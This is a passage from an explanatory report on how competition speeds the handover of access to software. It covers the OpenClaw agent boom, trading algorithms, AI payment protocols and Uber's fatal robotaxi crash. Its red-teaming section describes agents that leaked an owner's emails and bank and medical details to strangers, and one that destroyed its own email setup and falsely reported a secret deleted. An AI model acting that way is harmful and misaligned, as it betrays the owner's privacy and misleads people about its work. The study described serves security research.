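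On a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default reach every local file, every stored password and every service the machine is connected to. It can also write and run new code, which puts it at the top of the autonomy ranking by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues. A cautious owner can install it on a separate computer and connect only a few accounts. Many people in China bought a computer just for their agent. A separate computer protects the owner's files, but not the accounts connected to it.

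### A hobby project starts a race

OpenClaw had three earlier names and few users until late January 2026, when a post on the technology forum Hacker News drew attention to it, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article about the boom. It became one of the fastest-growing projects in the history of GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI, which wanted him to build its next generation of agents, and moved OpenClaw to an open-source foundation, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026).

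American companies hurried out products of their own. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* lists several launched within a few weeks in March. Nvidia, whose chief executive said every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy", offered services to make the software more secure. Anthropic let people use a phone to start tasks for an agent on their computer. Perplexity, an AI search company, advertised its agent as a safer alternative. Rivalry clearly sped up these launches, but the companies also competed on security. This gives some support to the "race to the top" predicted in *Who Can Say No?*, at least where the customer is a business that will have to explain any accident. However, products advertised as secure may still be insecure.

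In China the rush was larger. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on March 6 to have its engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. The title is Chinese slang for running an agent, after OpenClaw's red lobster logo. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and JD.com also embraced the software or a version of it, and newer AI companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax released their own versions. Most of these products installed with one click and used a Chinese model, which kept users' data on domestic servers or on their own machines.

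Tencent's chatbot trailed ByteDance's, with 109 million users to ByteDance's 315 million. But even without a rival, a cloud company would have had a reason to give away installations, because it charges for computing and agents use a lot of it. *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that agents process five to thirty times as much text per task as a chat does.

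Employees may have felt pressure too. Steinberger told Bloomberg that people might be fired for using OpenClaw at some American companies and for not using it at many Chinese ones. That was his impression, and he had an interest in the software's success.

### Local governments bid for agents

On March 7, the day after the queue at Tencent, Shenzhen's Longgang district published a draft policy with ten measures. By March 9, three other places had published similar drafts. The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that at least seven local governments had done so within days.

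The order of the first six in this table comes from Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*. The sums are maximums, converted from yuan.

| Local government | Order | What the draft offered |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | First, March 7 | $1.4 million in equity financing; $290,000 a year for a company that buys or builds agents; awards of $145,000; free installation |
| Wuxi High-Tech Zone | Second | $700,000 for uses in manufacturing, such as robots and automated inspection |
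| Changshu | Third | About $830,000; free installation and training |
| Hefei High-Tech Zone | Fourth | $1.4 million, including computing vouchers, data and equity support |
| Xiaoshan, Hangzhou | Later the same week | Free installation and subsidised computing |
| Qixia, Nanjing | Later the same week | Free offices and computing |
| Changzhou | Within days of the others | About $700,000, plus $280,000 for computing |

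Many of the measures were for "one-person companies", in which a founder works alone and uses AI agents as staff. Longgang and Hefei added free accommodation or cheap offices. Hefei also planned to let companies test agents in health care, manufacturing and city services, according to Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*.

Cheng notices that the packages were almost identical, so districts could compete only by offering more money or covering more uses. Cheng argues that districts, which used to compete for companies and jobs, were starting to compete for the number of agents running and the computing power they consumed. An official judged by such numbers has a reason to want more agents but little reason to want careful ones. The district gains the new company, while a leak of personal data may hurt people anywhere in the country. Similarly, each of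 the two firms in the earlier example was tempted to drop a check because others bore part of the loss.

Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments* quotes an official from an eastern province who said people in her position had to keep talking about AI, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind". Her city was preparing an OpenClaw policy, although she thought the province had little foundation for an AI industry. Lu Xu, an expert on Chinese law at Lancaster University, told Domino Theory that Beijing lets local governments experiment and that they try to outdo their neighbours. As an example, Xu cited the pressure on Jiangsu province from Zhejiang, whose capital, Hangzhou, leads in humanoid robots. Four of the seven governments in the table are in Jiangsu.

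The districts also had motives other than rivalry. They presented their drafts as part of "AI plus", a national plan to spread AI through the economy, and local officials were worried about unemployment. The same official thought many of the policies simply followed a trend. A year earlier her government had pushed staff to use the Chinese model DeepSeek, but by March 2026 they mostly used a ByteDance product. Competition probably explains the speed and size of the offers better than it explains why districts wanted AI.

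### Beijing urges caution

While the districts were bidding, national bodies warned about OpenClaw. China's National Vulnerability Database said that badly configured installations carried serious security risks. The national cyber emergency team published a guide for users, developers and cloud companies, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued its own advisories. On March 11 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned enterprises against installing OpenClaw on work devices. CFR says that state-owned enterprises and several schools banned the software outright, and that industry groups issued guidance for finance and manufacturing.

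Three days after the Bloomberg report, Longgang held an OpenClaw conference at which Moonshot's engineers installed the software for free. The warning concerned the state's own devices and the subsidies were for private companies, so the district was not defying an order. Still, parts of the state were paying others to take a risk that the state avoided with its own data. China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom* notes that Beijing had no unified policy and seemed to tolerate local experiments.

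At least one district included limits in its offer. *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings*, by Eduardo Baptista for Reuters on March 9, reports that Wuxi's draft would have required cloud platforms to block OpenClaw from directories of sensitive data. Competition for agents therefore did not remove every safeguard from the drafts, although a limit on cloud platforms would not protect someone who ran OpenClaw at home.

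In early May, three national agencies published joint guidance that encouraged safe use of AI agents and described nineteen kinds of application. A national rule could have stopped districts from outbidding one another, but the guidance, like the districts, promoted agents.

### What happened to the subsidies and the users

The drafts show how much districts were willing to promise, not how much they spent. Cheng was still calling them drafts on March 25. CFR's later account mentions cash rewards and free computing credits but no recipient or amount. Beijing was also becoming less tolerant of local subsidies in general because they had added to debt and industrial overcapacity. Premier Li Qiang raised the subject at a meeting on March 13, according to MERICS's *China’s energy security + Postponed Trump-Xi meeting + Negative list for local subsidies*. That discussion was about industrial policy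 as a whole.

Use of OpenClaw peaked within weeks. In mid-March the security company SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States. Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that the United States had more by September, and attributes this to the difficulty of setting the software up and the cost of running it. Weekly downloads passed 1.5 million in March, then fell back to their level before the boom, according to Huxiu's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026), an article about Steinberger. Version 2.0, released on August 31, was much easier to install and had new security features, but many users had already left. According to TMTPost's *小龙虾，散场了*, Tencent announced in September that it would close QClaw, one of its versions of OpenClaw, on December 24.

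Competition between companies can slow the spread of an agent as well as speed it up. Many people ran OpenClaw on Claude through a fixed-price subscription until Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover that use. Huxiu says this doubled their costs. Anthropic cited engineering constraints, while CFR points out that the change also favoured Anthropic's own agent.

Owners could take back the access they had given OpenClaw. In March, engineers charged about $72 to install it and also charged a fee to remove it. By April, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2026), some installers were making their money from removing it and recovering files that agents had deleted by mistake. Removing it was easy, probably because few people depended on the software yet, but removing an agent does not bring back data it has already sent elsewhere.

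Many people who gave up OpenClaw kept using agents. Huxiu describes users and volunteer programmers moving to competitors such as Hermes Agent, which was gaining more than ten times as many new GitHub followers each week as OpenClaw. OpenClaw's decline is good evidence that people can switch suppliers, but much weaker evidence that they would go back to working without an agent.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

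*Agents of Chaos* reports the most detailed public test of what can go wrong. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents and gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to find their weaknesses. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a virtual machine, an email account, access to a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line. Each agent also had an owner, but most of the attacks came from other people, who had no authority over it.

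The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents did most of what strangers asked as long as the request looked harmless. One gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number from its owner's mailbox, but sent the number, along with bank and medical details, when the outsider asked for the whole email.

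Some of the damage came from clumsy attempts to help. An outsider told one agent a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so, with the outsider's approval, it wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the provider's server, and the agent's owner had to rebuild the setup by hand. In another test, a researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other, and they did for at least nine days. A request to monitor a file left two programs running with nothing to stop them.

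Owners kept control when they noticed a problem. One researcher used an agent's real breach of privacy to press it for larger and larger concessions, until it agreed to leave the chat server. Its owner then told it that it could stay, and it did. In other tests, agents resisted, for instance by refusing to help forge an email's sender.

Most of the harm came from agents obeying the wrong person or misjudging what an action would do, and none of it resembled the work of a rogue system. The agents rarely used the scheduler to pursue anything on their own, and they kept asking for instructions even after their owners had told them to work independently.

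The study was designed to find out whether such failures can happen, so it did not measure how often they do. In a later version, Shapira and colleagues add that their setup went against OpenClaw's security advice to keep people the owner does not trust from contacting the agent directly. They had also removed restrictions that the software applies by default, so the results describe agents running without recommended limits.

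*Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites a finding, reported by the news site Mashable, that 63% of the OpenClaw installations connected to the internet had no authentication, so they did not check who was connecting. It also cites an analysis of 31,000 agent skills, 26% of which had weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The 63% figure covers only installations that an outsider could find online, and those may be the worst protected.

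There are many reports of losses, but they are anecdotal. Chinese users who called themselves "lobster victims" described agents that deleted documents or ignored orders. Gordon mentions agents that attackers tricked into uploading financial information and cryptocurrency wallet keys. Companies with professional security teams had trouble too. At Meta, an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. When a colleague followed the advice, some staff gained access to sensitive company and customer data, though Meta said it had no evidence that anyone had looked at the data.

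### How approval wears away

Asking a person before each action would prevent some of these accidents if the person paid attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also runs commands on the user's computer, and until August 2026 it asked first by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude Code records to examine how people use this check as they gain experience.

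People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but did so by stepping in when something needed correcting rather than by approving each step.

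The interruptions are evidence that people were still watching, but they are a different kind of check. The most common reason Anthropic found for them was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Few of the common reasons had much to do with danger. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, which leaves time to fix a badly planned program but may be too late to stop the agent from deleting a database. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped using the product.

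People also supervised harder work less closely. Among companies that connect their own software to Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Claude partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Overall, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a mistake.

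Later figures suggest that the approvals people did give offered little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that the requests could be removed. Still, the decline within a session fits Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's account of approval fatigue.

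Anthropic's data does not link any of this to competition, but competition could still matter to employers. Business customers who replaced approval requests with an automated check produced about 25% more code changes, though these teams may already have been more productive. A company that insists on human approval for every step would give up some of that output, even though human reviewers in the experiment missed six out of seven dangerous commands. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic began making it the default in August.

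## Access to money: automated trading and payments by AI agents

Financial firms let software act without human approval long before programmers did. Until the early 2000s, people handled most trades. Trading is now almost entirely electronic, and programs often choose what to buy or sell and send the order before a person could notice that a price had changed. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and are not AI agents, but firms have given them direct access to very large sums. AI agents that shop and pay are much newer, and the payments measured so far are small.

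### Why speed pays

Futures on the S&P 500 share index trade in Chicago, while SPY, a fund that follows the same index, trades on the stock exchanges. When the futures rise, the fund is worth more too, but for a moment somebody is still offering it at the old price. The first trader to accept that offer and sell the futures makes a nearly certain profit. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so even if ten firms react to the same news at the same instant with the same equipment, only one of them gets the profit.

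*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied this trade using millisecond-level data. The median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the gaps stayed just as profitable, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The paper estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

Competition changed who won the prize without making the prize smaller. Suppose two firms split a prize of 10 equally, and each can pay 3 for a faster connection. If only one pays, it wins the whole prize and keeps 7, and its rival gets nothing. If both pay, they still split the prize but keep only 2 each, instead of the 5 each would have kept if neither had paid. Whatever its rival does, each firm does better by paying, and the next improvement in speed starts the contest again. Real firms have paid for microwave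 links, undersea cables and rooftop space beside exchanges.

Ordinary market data leaves out orders that arrive too late, so for a long time nobody could count these races. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade. The average company in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, but the researchers estimate that races are worth roughly $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

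Races to take outdated offers leave investors with slightly worse prices, costing them about £5 on a £100,000 trade. Six firms won 82% of the races. All the other firms together supplied 58% of the outdated offers that racers took but did only 20% of the taking, which is direct evidence that slower firms lose money to faster ones. The waste comes from competition over the last few microseconds, and it does not show that automation was a mistake, since trading costs fell considerably as computers replaced people.

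Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them all at a single price. A lead of 10 microseconds would then help only with news that arrived in the last ten-thousandth of each interval, so firms would have to compete on price. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that traders would have no incentive to make their code less robust to gain speed. An exchange could impose batching on everyone who trades there. Most exchanges have nevertheless kept continuous trading, and they earn money by selling fast data feeds and nearby server space to firms competing on speed.

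### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, investigated the flash crash, the best-known failure of automated trading. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the staff's findings at length.

Prices were already volatile that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, the main futures on the S&P 500, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

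Such a rule is reasonable when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. During the crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, so meeting a 9% target required selling nearly eight times as fast. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within moments, at first bought some of the contracts, then sold heavily as the number of willing buyers shrank.

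By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen 5.1% in thirteen minutes. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

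The pause did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, there were more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many came from small investors, some of whom had left standing instructions to sell if the price dropped. Most prices had recovered by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled these extreme trades.

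CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the attention given to one seller. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the order a legitimate hedge and noted that it made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. But the order was very large compared with the 1,050 contracts that buyers still wanted at the bottom.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Just before a price moved, these traders were much more likely to take the last contracts available at that price than traditional market makers, who continually offer both to buy and to sell. On an ordinary day this costs slower traders a little. The researchers argue that the cost also leads market makers to take on less risk, leaving too few buyers for a large sale. They could not measure this effect directly, because the CFTC cut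 off academic access to the data after they published their first results. The speed race may have made the market more fragile, but this has not been proven.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its software. The SEC traced the accident to a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

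Knight's router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent these to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the software but did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

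In July 2012 Knight updated its router to handle a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors that would open on August 1. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician mistakenly copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the deployment.

From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read such messages, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, customer orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending new orders because it received no signal to stop. Engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then also began sending orders without stopping.

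In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions. The episode also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

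Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so the positions could grow to more than 3,000 times that amount. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

US rules already required better controls. The SEC proposed its market access rule before the flash crash and adopted it in November 2010. The rule requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the broker past a preset financial limit, or if it looks mistaken or duplicated. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. In March 2012, because of a drafting error, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes"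 to comply.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost. Within a year of the accident, Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

The Knight case only partly supports the argument about competition, because the firm's failures look more like ordinary carelessness than a decision to save time. Most of the loss fell on Knight itself, so it had good reason to be careful, and some of the missing checks were simple. The SEC found that double-checking the servers could have prevented the event. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it had fixed that problem without reviewing its other controls.

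Competition may have contributed in two ways. Regulators approved the exchange's new program on July 3, which left brokers four weeks to prepare if they wanted their customers to take part from the first day. Knight also lacked a control at the last point before orders left the router, where an extra step adds delay. But the SEC did not find that Knight omitted the control or rushed the update because of its competitors.

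### What the limits changed

Two weeks after the flash crash, Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told a Senate committee that the regulator was working with exchanges on pauses in the trading of individual stocks. US exchanges introduced a five-minute halt for any stock whose price changed too quickly. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of short pauses, which stop all traders at once, because traders can then return together and do not have to get ahead of one another.

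Trading pauses have since become routine on volatile days. On April 9, 2025, after the US government announced a suspension of new tariffs, automatic safeguards in share-index futures were triggered several times, according to the broker Interactive Brokers. CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth* reports that two days earlier, E-mini volume was about twice its first-quarter average, while the supply of waiting orders was 68% smaller than the week before. The same combination of heavy trading and few waiting orders made the 2010 crash so severe. A pause gives buyers time to return but does not ensure that they will.

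The market access rule deals with a different danger, a broker whose system fails. It would do little to stop many firms from selling at once while each stays within its limits. The fund that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 was using its program as intended. Neither measure removes the reward for being first. Removing it would require a change such as the auctions that Budish and colleagues propose.

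Exchanges can therefore interrupt automated trading within seconds and with little harm, and they do so regularly. Handing the decisions back to people would be much harder. A firm that did this alone would lose every race to automated competitors, and if all firms did it, investors would probably pay more to trade.

### How an AI agent pays

Mastercard and Visa announced payment schemes for AI agents on consecutive days in April 2025. In both, the agent receives a substitute card number that only it can use. The cardholder decides which agent may use the card and can limit how much that agent spends, and the bank that issued the card can still decline a payment. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced x402 the following month, and Google introduced AP2 in September.

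AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is the most explicit about who must check what. Each purchase needs two signed permissions, called mandates. One shows the shop that the agent may buy these goods, and the other shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign to approve it.

A user who will be away signs constraints in advance, and the agent later signs the purchase with its own digital key. The shop must check the purchase against the constraints and refuse it if it does not meet them. The company that holds the user's payment details must do the same for the payment. Both checks must use conventional code that always gives the same answer for the same input. Neither the checks nor the screen where the user signs may depend on a language model. According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, the constraints can include a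 budget, a list of approved sellers, a range of dates and a maximum number of repeat payments.

These checks protect users only if the constraints capture what they want. The agent drafts the constraints, so a user who has stopped reading approval requests carefully could sign something too broad. Some wishes are also hard to express in code. In an example from version 0.1 of AP2, a user asks for two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible, for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but not whether these were the best seats. The shop can require the user to come back and choose, or it can sell the cheapest tickets that qualify. The designers expect shops to weigh the risk of returns and unhappy customers against the sales they would lose by asking. Shops in close competition would then have a reason to ask less often.

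AP2 provides evidence about a disputed purchase but does not determine who pays. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red, the record supports the shop when the user signed to approve the basket, and the user when the agent bought the shoes on its own and broke the user's constraints. Each payment network then applies its own liability rules. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but it is less clear that a bad purchase counts as unauthorised when the cardholder chose the agent and let it buy.

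x402 suits purchases that are too small for a card, such as a tenth of a cent for one piece of data. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, describe how it works. The agent asks a website for something, and the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment from a digital wallet, usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. An intermediary then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the fee.

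This exchange doesn't require a person to approve the purchase or a second company to check it against a budget. Overall spending is limited only by the wallet's balance and any rules its provider sets. The intermediary never returns funds, so a buyer who wants a refund has to get it from the seller.

### Millions of payments, little money

x402 is the only one of these schemes that outsiders can measure in full, because its payments appear on public blockchains. Ling and colleagues examined every payment they could identify on Base, its main blockchain, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million in total, an average of 32 cents. Knight lost about ten times as much in one morning. Solana, a second blockchain, added 49.5 million payments worth $9 million by a rougher count.

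Even these figures greatly overstate how much agents buy. The researchers traced the source and destination of each wallet's money and sorted the payments on Base into three groups.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: between wallets that appear to be linked | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
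| To a recipient with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

In one linked group, 337 wallets with the same funder made 31.6 million payments to a single account, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder. Some payments within a linked group could be real purchases by customers of a company that manages their wallets. Automated, identical payments are not suspicious in themselves, since real agents make them too. But of the $12.8 million that reached apparently unrelated recipients, only $187,861 demonstrably went to a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue. The total value of real purchases is between $187,861 and $20.3 million.

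Inflating the count is cheap because the intermediaries pay the blockchain fees. Fees for all 136.7 million payments on Base totaled about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Companies decide how fast to move partly by how fast others seem to be moving, and people have used the payment counts as evidence that an economy of AI agents already exists. Inflated counts could therefore lead a company to rush to give its agents a wallet for fear of missing a market that hardly exists yet.

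### Limits that came before the losses

Trading firms automated first, and regulators added some of the strongest limits after something had gone wrong. AP2's designers built limits into the system while agents were still spending very little. Knight had a $2 million limit, but only its own staff could enforce it, and they had not connected it to anything. AP2 improves on this by requiring the shop and the payment company to refuse a purchase that breaks the user's limits, even if neither the agent nor its owner notices a problem.

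Several large companies entered the market within months of one another, and at least one of them made checks part of its product, which counts against the claim that competition always strips away checks. The likely reason for the checks is that shops, banks and card networks can all lose money when a payment goes wrong, and they will not accept payments from agents unless they know who is responsible. Establishing this is one of AP2's main stated aims. With x402, where the buyer carries most of the risk, the payment exchange contains far fewer checks. This difference fits the earlier example of the two firms, in which making a firm pay for the harm it caused changed its best choice. However, a specification does not guarantee that firms will follow it, and Knight's failure came more than a year after the market access rule took effect.

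AP2's limits also protect one user at a time. They would stop an agent that spent too much, as a working control would have stopped Knight's router, but they would not prevent a repeat of the flash crash, in which many programs each did what their owners had asked. If thousands of agents had permission to buy the same tickets or sell the same shares at a certain price, every transaction could pass its checks while the combined effect harmed everyone. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar AI models might take the same positions and make a crisis worse by reacting in the same way. Stock exchanges can pause the whole market when that happens, but AP2 has no equivalent.

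For now, individual users can take back an agent's access to their money fairly easily by cancelling the substitute card number, emptying the wallet or letting the permission expire. AP2's designers recommend that each permission last no longer than the task requires. Withdrawing access would be harder for a business that had dismissed its purchasing staff or whose suppliers dealt only with agents, but payment volumes don't suggest that many businesses have reached that point.

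## Access to vehicles: robotaxis from Uber to Waymo and Tesla

Robotaxis are taxis driven by software. They share the street with people who never agreed to take part, and a collision can't be undone the way a bank can refund a payment that an AI agent made by mistake. Armed forces also use driverless vehicles and drones, under very different rules. A robotaxi company usually hands over control in two steps: the software first drives with a safety driver ready to take over, and later the company removes the safety driver. In the United States, state governments decide what to require before each step.

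### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving unit had fitted with its own sensors and software. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The agency's investigators used the car's records to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash.

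| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, outside the car's path | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
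| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The software registered an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software began a plan to slow gently |
| 0.02 | No change | The safety driver took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

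Uber's software waited one second before responding to an emergency, in case of a false alarm and to give the safety driver time to act. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the software would only slow the car gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

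Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's factory system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and ran both systems together. The radar conflict was a real engineering problem, but Uber could have solved it before putting the cars on public roads.

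With both functions off, safety depended on the person in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, just as they are bad at reading a long series of approval requests. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely reviewed the recordings.

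Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver in Uber's test cars to log the software's mistakes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who logged mistakes on a tablet. The company told investigators that the tablet had made logging easier and that the change let it run more test cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the same two employees could now cover twice as many miles. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some staff had objected on safety grounds.

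### How far rivalry explains it

Uber's leaders spoke of self-driving cars as a race. In 2016 its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said that if Uber was not at least "tied for first", a rival's cheaper network would put it out of business, Fortune (2016) reported. Anthony Levandowski, the engineer he hired from Google's self-driving car project, texted him that "second place is first loser", according to ABS-CBN's *Uber vs Google*. Reuters' *Kalanick takes the stand in Waymo trial* (2018) reports that Kalanick later testified he had recruited Levandowski because Uber was behind.

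Uber was still far behind at the time of the crash. Its cars were failing to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions, while those of Waymo, the former Google project, averaged almost 5,600, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. The companies drove on different roads, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. Uber nevertheless planned to open a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018. Sherman's *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018) reports that a manager had also warned Uber's leaders by email about frequent accidents.

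Business Insider reported a more personal motive, based on internal documents and seven current and former employees. Managers feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick, would cancel the project, and they wanted to give him a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 a product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They cited safety, saying a sudden stop could surprise other drivers. Some staff could also earn bonuses for reaching milestones quickly.

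Uber's removal of the second employee from its test cars is better evidence of a deployment race than the braking decision. It let Uber accumulate miles faster at a time when the industry treated miles as a measure of progress. The braking decision has a plausible technical explanation, and the pressure behind it came partly from managers protecting their jobs, though those jobs were at risk largely because Uber was losing to its competitors.

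States were competing too. California regulators stopped Uber's tests in San Francisco in December 2016, after its cars ran red lights. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed them and companies did not have to apply before testing. Arizona hoped to attract an industry with looser rules, as Chinese districts did with subsidies for OpenClaw.

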